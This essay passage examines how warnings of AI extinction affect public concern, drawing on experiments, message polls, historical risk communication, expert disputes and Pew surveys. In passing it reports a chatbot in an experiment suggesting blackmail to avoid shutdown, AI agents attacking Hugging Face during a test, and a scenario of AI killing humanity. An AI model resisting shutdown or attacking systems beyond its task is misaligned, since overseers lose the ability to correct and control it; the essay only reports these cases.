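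Many others have made the same argument since. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 Nature editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. In *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, Albergotti (2026) wrote that people who blindly believe such warnings will miss real risks, such as economic upheaval.

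The argument depends on several causal claims, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers one at a time, starting with the claim that talk of extinction creates hype and brings in investment. ChatGPT's success could more simply explain both the investment and the talk, because it attracted investors and made people worry about where AI was heading. Even if the talk did bring in money, it would not follow that anyone gave less attention to bias. That would require concern about one danger to displace concern about another, either in people's minds or in the institutions that decide what to report, fund and regulate.

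### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of existential risk make people less concerned about the harms AI already causes. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, all American except for 1,500 British people in the second experiment.

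Some participants saw five news headlines, each with an opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others saw five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

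The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average rating. The last column gives the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests Hoes and Gilardi ran. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if this figure is below 0.05.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected probability |
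|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
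| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about 6 or 7% of the five-point scale. Only one of the seven rows about immediate harm shows any fall, whereas we would expect clear falls if the distraction argument were right about individuals. That fall, from the second experiment, just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question with a larger sample. Their figures for the repeat imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a fall as large as the first one is unlikely.

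People in every group also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because existential harm could mean the end of humanity. This fits Schubert and colleagues' finding that most people do not see extinction as uniquely bad until someone asks them to think about the future it would destroy.

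Hoes announced the result online by saying that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom", which suggests she was not hoping to vindicate people who fear extinction. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* called this wording obnoxious but welcomed the result.

An important weakness of the experiments is that participants can rate both extinction and misinformation a 9, whereas somebody with one evening to volunteer or £20 to donate has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people to rank harms against each other, but they based their conclusion on the ratings. Participants also saw the headlines only once.

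### What newspapers and legislators attend to

Newspaper space and parliamentary time are limited, so talk of extinction could crowd out other subjects there even if readers can worry about both. Hoes and Gilardi did not study this. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that their result counts against a simple version of the argument about individuals, but notes that it leaves open the effect on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes was careful to say that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

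The British government had its AI Security Institute concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks rather than bias. Critics could blame this choice on the scientists who signed open letters about extinction, but that is hard to justify, because weapons and cyberattacks are not extinction and the government was also eager to attract AI companies.

Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability, suggests another way the argument could be true. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (April 2026), she said that money pouring into groups for and against AI safety had polarised the field. She said policymakers now either embrace "AI safety" or push back against it, just when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. If she is right, a legislator who dislikes talk of extinction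 may also dismiss rules against discrimination. Testing this would require comparing legislators' votes on such rules before and after they began to associate the rules with warnings of extinction.

### Jobs and children against extinction

The complaint that extinction warnings fail to mobilise people comes largely from within the AI safety movement. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) accept that AI could cause human extinction and want policies to prevent it, but they argue that campaigners should talk to the public mainly about everyday harms.

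A poll on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. It used a method called "maximum difference scaling". Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. Each person therefore saw each message about three times on average, alongside different messages. A message that people choose as best much more often than as worst gets a high score, and one that they choose equally often as best and worst scores about zero.

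This method made people choose between messages instead of rating each one. When asked for ratings, many people give high marks to everything, which makes it hard to tell a good message from an excellent one.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. The messages about children did well whatever the exact wording. Existential risk had the lowest average score. It came last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's summary calls it the weakest theme "across all demographics".

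Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which could kill millions, did better than messages about mental health or inequality, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People often picked the messages on those two everyday subjects as the least compelling, so the ranking doesn't split neatly between everyday harms and catastrophes. The low score for mental health also came mostly from a single message, in which someone says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme scored about zero. If one clumsy message out of three can lower a theme's score that much, three better messages about extinction might have done noticeably better than the ones Trippenbach and colleagues chose.

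The claim that AI is making people dumber also did poorly in Engagious's 2026 focus groups, because participants who used AI didn't feel any dumber themselves. The groups were much more willing to believe it about children. People can check a warning about everyday life against their own experience, which helps campaigners only when that experience matches the warning.

### Choosing a message and taking action

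Trippenbach and colleagues say a message "mobilises" people if respondents picked it as the one that would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Nobody took such action in the study. People are not always good at predicting what will influence them, as responses to the fake argument about music production in the AI Impacts survey showed.

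The scores are also relative, so one theme would have come first and another last whether all 18 messages had a strong effect or none had any. The study had no group that read no message, so it can't show that messages about extinction fail, only that people preferred the others.

Focus groups gave a further reason for caution about the winning theme, jobs. Participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position, so a message about jobs might prompt them to do that instead of taking political action.

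The lead author, Philip Trippenbach, works for the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to get the public to care about AI. His co-authors came from Seismic, the communications agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They want to reduce the risk of extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want a result that makes that risk hard to talk about. But Seismic, which The Philadelphia Inquirer describes as a group of marketing veterans, had already settled on a strategy. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) reported in July that people see AI as a threat to their relationships, their children's prospects and their work, and described five groups in which public opinion was "tinder-dry". The message test three months later supported what the foundation already believed, and its staff helped write the messages.

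The July announcement was based on a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Of these, 60% worried about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about it causing mass unemployment. About half of parents said they would worry if their child made friends with an AI. People who wanted more regulation outnumbered those satisfied with the current rules by three to one.

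The survey is weaker evidence against warnings about superintelligence than it first seems. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in various polls, including Seismic's, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, about as many as worry about relationships or jobs. Extinction falls to the bottom when people have to rank their concerns. The top concern may also vary by country. Futurion (2026), a Swedish think tank that worked with Seismic, found Swedes most pessimistic about AI's effects on disinformation and unemployment.

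### Why extinction might be a hard subject

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they pay more attention to things they can relate to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred this from research on other subjects and that no one has tested it on messages about AI.

The first explanation looks doubtful. In the health experiments Tannenbaum and colleagues reviewed, mentioning death made no reliable difference, and the headlines Hoes and Gilardi used made people more concerned about catastrophe. The stories that made child safety such a powerful subject are also about death. In August 2025, news coverage of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, led to a surge in Google searches for "AI suicide". Searches for "AI regulation"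 also rose, which had not happened after the Center for AI Safety's statement or the Bletchley Park summit.

The third explanation fits this better, because any parent can imagine losing a child. Trippenbach and colleagues also use it to answer the objection that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, changed public opinion about a threat to civilisation. They reply that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions of them had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. People warning about AI in 2025 had nothing comparable to refer to.

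In July 2026 Engagious tested a script that asked Americans to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the attack on Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They stopped treating future dangers as scaremongering. Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time and gives no figures, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Still, people may have been rejecting extinction warnings because they came without an example, rather than because the subject was too large or grim.

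A warning of extinction can also raise a more everyday worry, such as parents' fear for their children. Shammas (2026), in *Parents confront a new fear*, reported for CNN on parents who had read warnings that AI might end humanity and wondered whether it would happen before their children grew up. Trippenbach and colleagues tested children and existential risk as separate themes, so their results do not show how well a message combining the two would work.

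### Looking for a mass audience in 2026

For about a decade, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Some AI safety groups now pay people with large followings on YouTube and TikTok to explain AI to the general public. FLI has funded 30 such projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI's own videos received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while an episode of a popular science series that it sponsored got 1.8 million.

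They changed their message less consistently. One eight-week fellowship in California required creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe. Janet Oganah, a fellow whose audience is mostly women, talks about AI mainly in terms of jobs. Other videos discuss how fast AI is improving or how existing systems misbehave. FLI's Protect What's Human advertisements do not mention extinction.

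But some creators have found that the grimmest version attracts the most viewers. Drew Spartz made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", and then it reached 10 million views. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade, tells strangers in bars and airports that he thinks "we might all die", and says they want to hear more. Neither example proves that Seismic is wrong, because people can click on a video about murder or talk to a stranger without contacting their representative.

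In *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, a canvasser for politicians who favour AI safety reports that voters had become willing to discuss existential risk within about six months, and that other volunteers found the same. These are doorstep impressions from people who wanted the conversations to go well, but they suggest that a ranking from October 2025 may already be out of date.

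Attendance at protests is less encouraging. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a march against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them white men. AI-generated coverage showed a dense crowd around a banner reading "SAVE OUR JOBS". The real signs were more obscure, including one with a plea for companies' computer chips to shatter.

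### From safer chatbots to superintelligence

Even if Seismic is right and a campaign about jobs and children gets a million people to write to their representatives, it helps to prevent extinction only if this support carries over to policies that would restrain superintelligence. Nate Soares doubts that the support would carry over.

Trippenbach and colleagues think it could. They compare AI to the environment, where people who cared about clean air, wildlife or energy eventually came to support the same policies. They argue that public anger about suicides could lead to laws that require safety tests before release, independent audits, whistleblower protection and liability for harm. Once a government has inspectors with the power to stop a product, it can send them to look for other dangers.

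Under such laws, an inspector who checks how a chatbot talks to unhappy teenagers will not find out whether the system would deceive its makers or copy itself to another computer. Tests before release may also come too late, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. So a legislature would have to extend the inspectors' powers to systems that companies use only internally, and voters who had asked for safer chatbots might see no need for that.

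Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the carry-over is "contingent" and warn that a campaign could stall at age limits or parental controls, which calm the public without giving the government wider powers. Companies might also portray the campaign as a moral panic. The essay *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public* shows how that could begin. It cites a British study in which warnings about extinction did poorly and warnings about warfare, the environment, jobs and children did better, and it tells readers to expect a flood of such messages from people who want to raise alarm about AI.

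Concern about jobs may be an even less reliable way to build support for a ban on superintelligence than concern about children. A translator who fears for her income has good reason to oppose even a safe AI that translates as well as she does. The ban FLI proposes would allow such tools, so it would not help her. If the government promised her a generous income, she might drop her objections while companies went on building superintelligence. If a halt to AI development caused a recession, people who had joined the campaign because they wanted to protect jobs could turn against it.

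No published experiment seems to have tested whether support carries over in this way, though a few results are partly relevant. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, a text about AI's electricity use made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, so worry about one harm can spread to others. In the first experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, worry spread from existential risk to immediate harms, although the evidence for this was weaker when they tested it again. Both results concern beliefs about AI rather than support for a law.

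Engagious came closer to testing support for policies. In its July groups, people supported six proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The list in its final script includes government tests of AI systems, a duty to report dangerous incidents, a "kill switch" and tighter export controls on AI chips. Some conservative men worried that China would ignore any rules America set for itself, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement. So campaigners may not need to convince everyone about extinction to win support for some measures that would help prevent it. But the list did not include a ban on superintelligence, which is a much more demanding measure than a kill switch.

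Researchers could test this properly by randomly assigning people to a message about children, a message about extinction or no message, then asking all of them about both chatbot rules and a ban on superintelligence. An easier first step is to use the data Hoes and Gilardi have already published. One of their groups read only about immediate harms, and their second experiment also measured support for AI policies. Anyone can therefore check whether reading about bias and misinformation made people more worried about extinction or more willing to regulate AI.

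## What does a scientist risk by sounding alarmed, or by reassuring?

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider told *Discover* magazine in 1989 that scientists who speak in public face a "double ethical bind". As scientists, they must tell the whole truth, including every doubt and qualification. But they also want to prevent disasters, which takes public support and therefore media coverage. Journalists prefer frightening scenarios to long lists of doubts. Schneider thought no formula could settle this and that each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, adding, "I hope that means being both."

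Critics have often quoted him without that last sentence, which makes him sound as if he recommended exaggeration. He later explained that he tried to do both by looking for metaphors that conveyed urgency and uncertainty together, and by writing articles and books that covered the doubts he had no time to mention on television.

Scientists can also err by being too cautious. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues reviewed how earlier climate projections had turned out, and concluded in 2013 that scientists had tended to understate several effects of warming. In 2007, for example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change left a possible acceleration of polar ice flow out of its main figures for sea-level rise because nobody could model it well. Brysse and her colleagues called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and blamed it on a scientific culture of restraint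 and distrust of dramatic claims.

AI researchers may not share it. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

### Emphasis and exaggeration

A scientist who sees a one in ten chance that AI destroys humanity can honestly open with that danger or with the diseases AI might cure. But the scientist would mislead listeners by saying that AI will kill everyone, or by claiming a chance of one in two because a bigger number gets more attention. Saying "there is nothing to worry about" would mislead them just as badly. It is harder to judge whether words like "could" and "unlikely" are misleading, because "unlikely" can describe a chance of one in five or one in five thousand, and listeners have to guess the number.

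Even a careful number can change as people repeat it. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability. Evan Hubinger gave a figure of more than 10%, but for "the next decade", which runs to 2036. The Irish Times then described a forecast of a more than 10% chance by the next football World Cup, in 2030. Neither man had said this, and it is much more alarming than Hubinger's estimate.

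### Burning oil wells and mad cows

In January 1991, Carl Sagan, the best-known astronomer in America, warned that if Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke might ruin harvests in much of South Asia. He had helped develop the theory of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities rises high enough to block sunlight for months, and he thought smoke from the wells might do something similar on a smaller scale.

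The troops set fire to more than 600 wells. The sky over parts of the Gulf went dark at noon and temperatures there fell by several degrees, but little smoke reached the stratosphere and Asia's harvests survived. Sagan had been too confident about one step in his argument, how high the smoke would rise. He later listed the forecast among his mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World*. The failed forecast gave critics of nuclear winter a useful argument. Nobody seems to have measured whether the public trusted him or other scientists less afterwards.

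The British government made the opposite mistake about BSE, or "mad cow disease". A scientific working party reported in 1989 that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but added that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong. Officials repeated the reassurance far more often than the warning. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably infected people, and nearly 180 people in Britain have died of the human form of the disease.

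An official inquiry led by a senior judge, Lord Phillips, found in 2000 that ministers had not lied, because they sincerely believed the risk was remote. They were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction, and the inquiry concluded that their "campaign of reassurance was a mistake" and that the public felt betrayed in 1996 and lost confidence in what the government said about risk. The inquiry reached this view by judgement, not by comparing surveys from before and after. Beef sales fell by roughly 40% at first, but that may reflect fear of beef rather than distrust of the government.

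Researchers have measured the effects of mistaken warnings more directly for tornadoes. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes kill more Americans in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29% more deaths. In a later survey, Joseph Ripberger and colleagues found that people who thought their local warnings were inaccurate trusted the weather service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter. Both findings are correlations, but they suggest that false alarms can lead to deaths.

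People can learn how reliable tornado warnings are because they hear many of them, but they have no such record for warnings of extinction. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 10%, another puts it at 0.1%, and you think each is equally likely to be right. Both expect humanity to survive until then, one with 90% confidence and the other with 99.9%. If it does, your confidence in the more worried researcher should fall only from 50% to about 47% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.999)).

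Newspapers will probably be much harsher than that. A researcher who warns of extinction also can't get credit for being right, because nobody would be left to give it. Scientists who want the public to be able to check their judgement therefore need to predict events that people would survive and could observe, such as AI agents breaking out of a test, and admit when they are wrong.

### Gary Marcus and Carissa Véliz on extinction by 2030

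Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has criticised the claims of AI companies for years. Two days after Coxon's post, Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told readers and a worried-looking CNN presenter that they could stop thinking about humans going extinct by 2030. He defended Coxon against people spreading lies about his career, and accepted that Coxon was in a position to report what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe. But he saw little reason to think people who train AI models know much about how the rest of the world works.

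Marcus wrote that even if machines became superintelligent and wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how they would kill everyone. He found the attempt in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book unconvincing. Benthall (2026) similarly argued in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* that whether anyone could make a virus that kills everyone is a question about biology, and that AI researchers have not established the answer. If they are right to worry about such viruses, he argued, we should also be alarmed about how little we invest in studying and preventing them.

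This is a good reason to ask virologists and military historians as well as programmers. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that you can be sure of losing to a strong chess program without knowing which moves it will play. The comparison supports the claim that a superintelligence would be hard to defeat, but it is less convincing as an argument that everybody would die, because a chess program doesn't have to find eight billion people across a planet.

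Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reports that Marcus expects AI to cause deaths and considers self-regulation by the companies inadequate, so he is not telling people that AI is safe. He may therefore agree with Coxon that governments should act but disagree about what they should fear.

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford who wrote a book about prediction, told The Irish Times that forecasts are guesses, influenced by what the forecaster wants. In her book, she contrasts two studies. In one, nine expert forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. In the other, a larger group, including people with good forecasting records, put the chance of extinction from AI by the end of this century at 0.38%. She suspects that the second group is closer to the truth, but mainly takes the gap as a sign that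 "we are clueless".

Some of that gap comes from the questions, which concern different outcomes and dates. Ignorance also doesn't show that a danger is small. The scientists who advised the government on BSE knew very little about it, which was a good reason for caution.

Véliz also thinks that panicking over such forecasts increases the risk, because frightened people may be paralysed or hand power to whoever promises safety. She offers no figures for this. Johanna Roniger's experiment gives some reason to doubt that fear paralyses people, since the frightened readers in it were slightly more likely to say they would look for information. The concern about power is harder to dismiss, because some of the loudest warnings come from people who run AI companies.

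Alarm has also raised fears of violence. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, but it got no further than the gate. Newell Street's *On AI Doom* reports that the attacker carried writings about near-certain extinction, and argues that his beliefs were close to those of many leading campaigners. In *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs*, Liron Shapira, a member of the campaign group PauseAI, replies that the man had only joined the group's online forum and posted about 30 messages. When he hinted that he might take matters into his own hands, Shapira says, other members told him this was not what they do. A single attacker can't show that warnings cause violence, but campaigners who describe death as nearly certain have a particular duty to say clearly which responses they reject.

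### Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has criticised fears of AI extinction since at least 2018. In a comment published in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained of a "chain of abstract reasoning" that adds one dubious assumption after another. Such chains are weaker than they seem, since five independent steps that are each 80% likely have only a 33% chance of all being true. But if there are several separate ways for things to go wrong, the chance that at least one of them happens is higher than the chance of any single one.

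On 20 September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, tired of hearing people like himself called paranoid, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He thinks formal debates reward clever insults and reduce a complicated subject to two sides. He praised Alexander's integrity but stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous, including the one where an AI told to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material.

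According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese report on the letter, Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and didn't expect companies to release them so recklessly. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unrestrained AI agents seriously. He argues that talk of doom doesn't help, and that careful engineering, independent oversight and human control would reduce these dangers.

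Alexander replied that Pinker's public writing on the subject had been "dishonorable". He also answered Pinker's argument that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep growing until a machine surpasses us at everything. He pointed out that a cruise ship is bigger than a person, even though "big" can refer to height, weight or volume. AI models that are better at translation also tend to be better at writing poems and forecasting politics. Alexander quoted Pinker doubting in 2022 and 2023 that models would improve much. Models then failed at questions as simple as adding one trophy to two, but their successors answered such questions easily.

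The quotations show that scientists who reassure the public risk their credibility. Pinker's doubts about AI's abilities could be checked, and they proved wrong within a few years. He could still be right about extinction, because a very capable system might have no wish to harm anyone, and in his letter he accuses his opponents of confusing intelligence with a desire to dominate. But readers who remember his earlier doubts have some reason to trust his later ones less.

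Pinker went on the attack in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which opens with a passage from AI 2027, a scenario Alexander helped to write in 2025. In one of the scenario's endings, an AI cures most diseases, then infects nearly everyone with engineered germs in 2030 and hunts down the survivors with drones. Pinker notes that 2027 was then about six weeks away, and that its writers had considered it the most likely year for AI to reach the decisive stage, although their median estimates were somewhat later.

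Marcus complains that nobody explains how AI would kill everyone, while Pinker ridicules people who do, so scientists can hardly satisfy both. A detailed story is easier to imagine than a general warning, but each added detail makes it less likely to come true, and including a date makes the story easy to call a false alarm. Scientists who publish a scenario should at least say how likely they think the whole scenario is, as distinct from the chance of any disaster of that kind.

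Pinker cites estimates by Alexander that range from one in five to one in three. Robbins (2026), in the satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker's description of such figures as "moods with decimal points". Alexander's figures vary enough to support the complaint about precision. Readers can still learn from them that he considers extinction far more likely than Pinker does, which they could not learn from the word "possible". Robbins also points out that both men consider AI dangerous, want it regulated and oppose a ban, which readers might miss if they followed only the insults.

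### Are the companies' warnings marketing?

Many critics suspect that companies warn of extinction because it sells their products. A company that says its AI could destroy the world is also saying its AI is extraordinarily powerful, which may appeal to investors. Benthall noted that the warnings of September 2026 came when AI companies were about to sell shares to the public. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx advised caution about the industry's warnings, and Véliz thinks marketing may at least partly explain some of them.

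Coxon resigned, but most insiders who predict doom keep their jobs. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* argues that these insiders want the public to accept that AI is inevitable, and to ask how companies should build it instead of whether they should.

A warning's sincerity doesn't determine whether it is true or whether it helps the company. Marcus accepts that at least some insiders are sincere, but thinks a decade of such warnings has made the leading companies richer and more powerful. "Everytime they scream that AI is going to kill us all," he writes, investors add billions more. He gives no evidence that the warnings, rather than the success of products like ChatGPT, brought in the money.

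Coxon anticipated the charge, writing that this was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, people at AI companies also err on the side of least drama in public. The suspicion of marketing is also much less plausible for some messengers than for others. Geoffrey Hinton left Google before he began to warn the public, and Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban the product.

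Tyler Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups have been promoting the idea that safety warnings are a paid-for "psyop", because they want AI to stay unregulated. He admits that many well-funded groups are also trying to spread warnings about AI. Money on both sides is a reason to examine everyone's arguments, but it isn't evidence of how dangerous AI is.

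### When the person building it gives the warning

In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, the economist and blogger Noah Smith (2026) compares AI companies to a salesman with a cursed microwave oven that cooks perfectly but will leave the buyer's family unable to work and has a 2 to 25% chance of wiping out humanity. He takes the two percentages from statements by Sam Altman and by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

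The message is confusing because these men's actions don't match their words. If a stranger shouts that a bridge is about to collapse and then drives onto it, you may conclude that he doesn't believe his own warning or that he is reckless. He might also think that someone worse will drive across if he doesn't, but he would have to explain this, and it would still sound odd.

Smith believes this last reason explains most of what the companies do. People at OpenAI and Anthropic fear that Elon Musk or the Chinese Communist Party will build superintelligence if they don't. He suggests that some may also be tempted by the hope that AI will let them live for centuries. He considers their fears sincere, and thinks "our version is less likely to kill you, so please regulate us all" would be a fairly reasonable message. But he expects most people to disbelieve warnings about superintelligence until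 it is too late, and would rather the companies talked about terrorists using AI.

Amodei tried to bring his words and conduct closer together in September 2026. According to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" called for companies to slow down together so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were the attack on Hugging Face and the prospect of AI that improves itself without human help. Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the former head of DeepMind, quickly agreed.

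This partly answers the complaint that insiders never want to slow down. It doesn't fully answer the complaint about inevitability, because Amodei still wants to build the technology, at what he calls a "balanced rate". His position also depends on what competitors do, so a sceptic can say that a company loses nothing by promising to slow down if everyone else does.

A company that gives something up alone is easier to believe. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company without waiting for other companies to do the same, and Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* reports that OpenAI decided not to release its latest model because of safety concerns. Two years earlier, in "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei worried that praising AI would make him sound like a propagandist, and critics now suspect him of propaganda when he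 warns about it too.

### Whom people believe

People are more persuaded by speakers who seem to argue against their own interests. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker courts but was very persuasive when he argued for stronger ones. The head of an AI company who warns about AI and asks for regulation should therefore be convincing, as long as listeners think regulation would hurt the company. If they see the warning as advertising, he loses this advantage because he seems to be serving his own interests.

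The little evidence on AI is mixed. Engagious's script citing AI executives convinced liberals more than conservatives. Brodeur and colleagues found a scientist about as persuasive as a news outlet, though neither had an obvious product to sell.

A 2017 experiment by John Kotcher and colleagues suggests that recommending a policy does not always damage a scientist's credibility. They showed 1,235 Americans a post by a fictional climate scientist. Readers found him about as credible when he called for action on climate change as when he only reported findings. His credibility suffered only when he recommended building nuclear power stations. A call to ban superintelligence might be more like the nuclear proposal than a general call for action, and nobody has run the same test on AI.

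Admitting uncertainty also seems to reduce trust less than scientists fear. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments in 2020, one of them on the BBC News website. Giving a number with a range around it reduced trust only slightly, while saying vaguely that the figure might be higher or lower reduced it more. The figures were mostly facts about the present, such as unemployment, so the finding may not apply to forecasts about superintelligence. Still, it suggests that a scientist would lose less trust by saying "I think the chance is between 5 and 20%" than by saying "nobody really knows".

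In a 2020 review of experiments on scientific uncertainty, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that news of disagreement between experts often made people less willing to believe a claim, while ranges and margins of error usually did not. In the first AI Impacts survey of arguments, people who saw counterarguments also tended to lower their estimates of the risk. But AI researchers do disagree, so a scientist who hid this to be more persuasive would mislead the public.

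Journalists can also distort a disagreement by the way they present it. In 2016 Derek Koehler told people how many experts were on each side of various questions, and also showed some participants a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at distinguishing questions on which experts mostly agreed from questions on which they were divided, even though both groups had the same numbers.

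In September 2026, the outlet Zeteo commissioned a pair of essays like this, by Soares and Paris Marx, who compares the extinction story to a science fiction film. The same month, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Mounk interviewed Kaplan, a computer scientist who considers the risk about as pressing as an alien landing, and pointed readers to another article for the opposing view. AI researchers are much more divided than climate scientists, so presenting two opposing views is less misleading for AI than for climate change. But each pair sets someone who thinks disaster is very likely against someone who thinks it is barely worth considering. Readers might never hear from the many researchers who are hopeful about AI and still put the chance of catastrophe at 5 or 10%.

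## How has public opinion moved while these messages circulated?

A few polling organisations began asking about AI before the open letters of 2023 and have kept asking since. Their results can show how opinion changed while scientists were warning the public, but only where the pollsters used the same wording each time, which few did. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run data is rare and that most surveys offer only a snapshot. For example, if a pollster asked in 2023 whether AI was "likely" to end humanity, and in 2026 whether people were "concerned" that it might, the share answering yes would probably rise sharply even if nobody had changed their mind.

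### A jump in 2023

The best American polling series is in Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026). Pew has asked every year since 2021 whether people feel more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited. Each party's figure includes independents who lean towards it.

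| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% |

Almost all of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Pew ran the 2022 survey in December, about two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and the 2023 survey the next summer, after the pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement. The figure for all adults has hardly moved since, although Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many others kept warning the public. Either their warnings had little effect on general concern about AI, or something else offset that effect.

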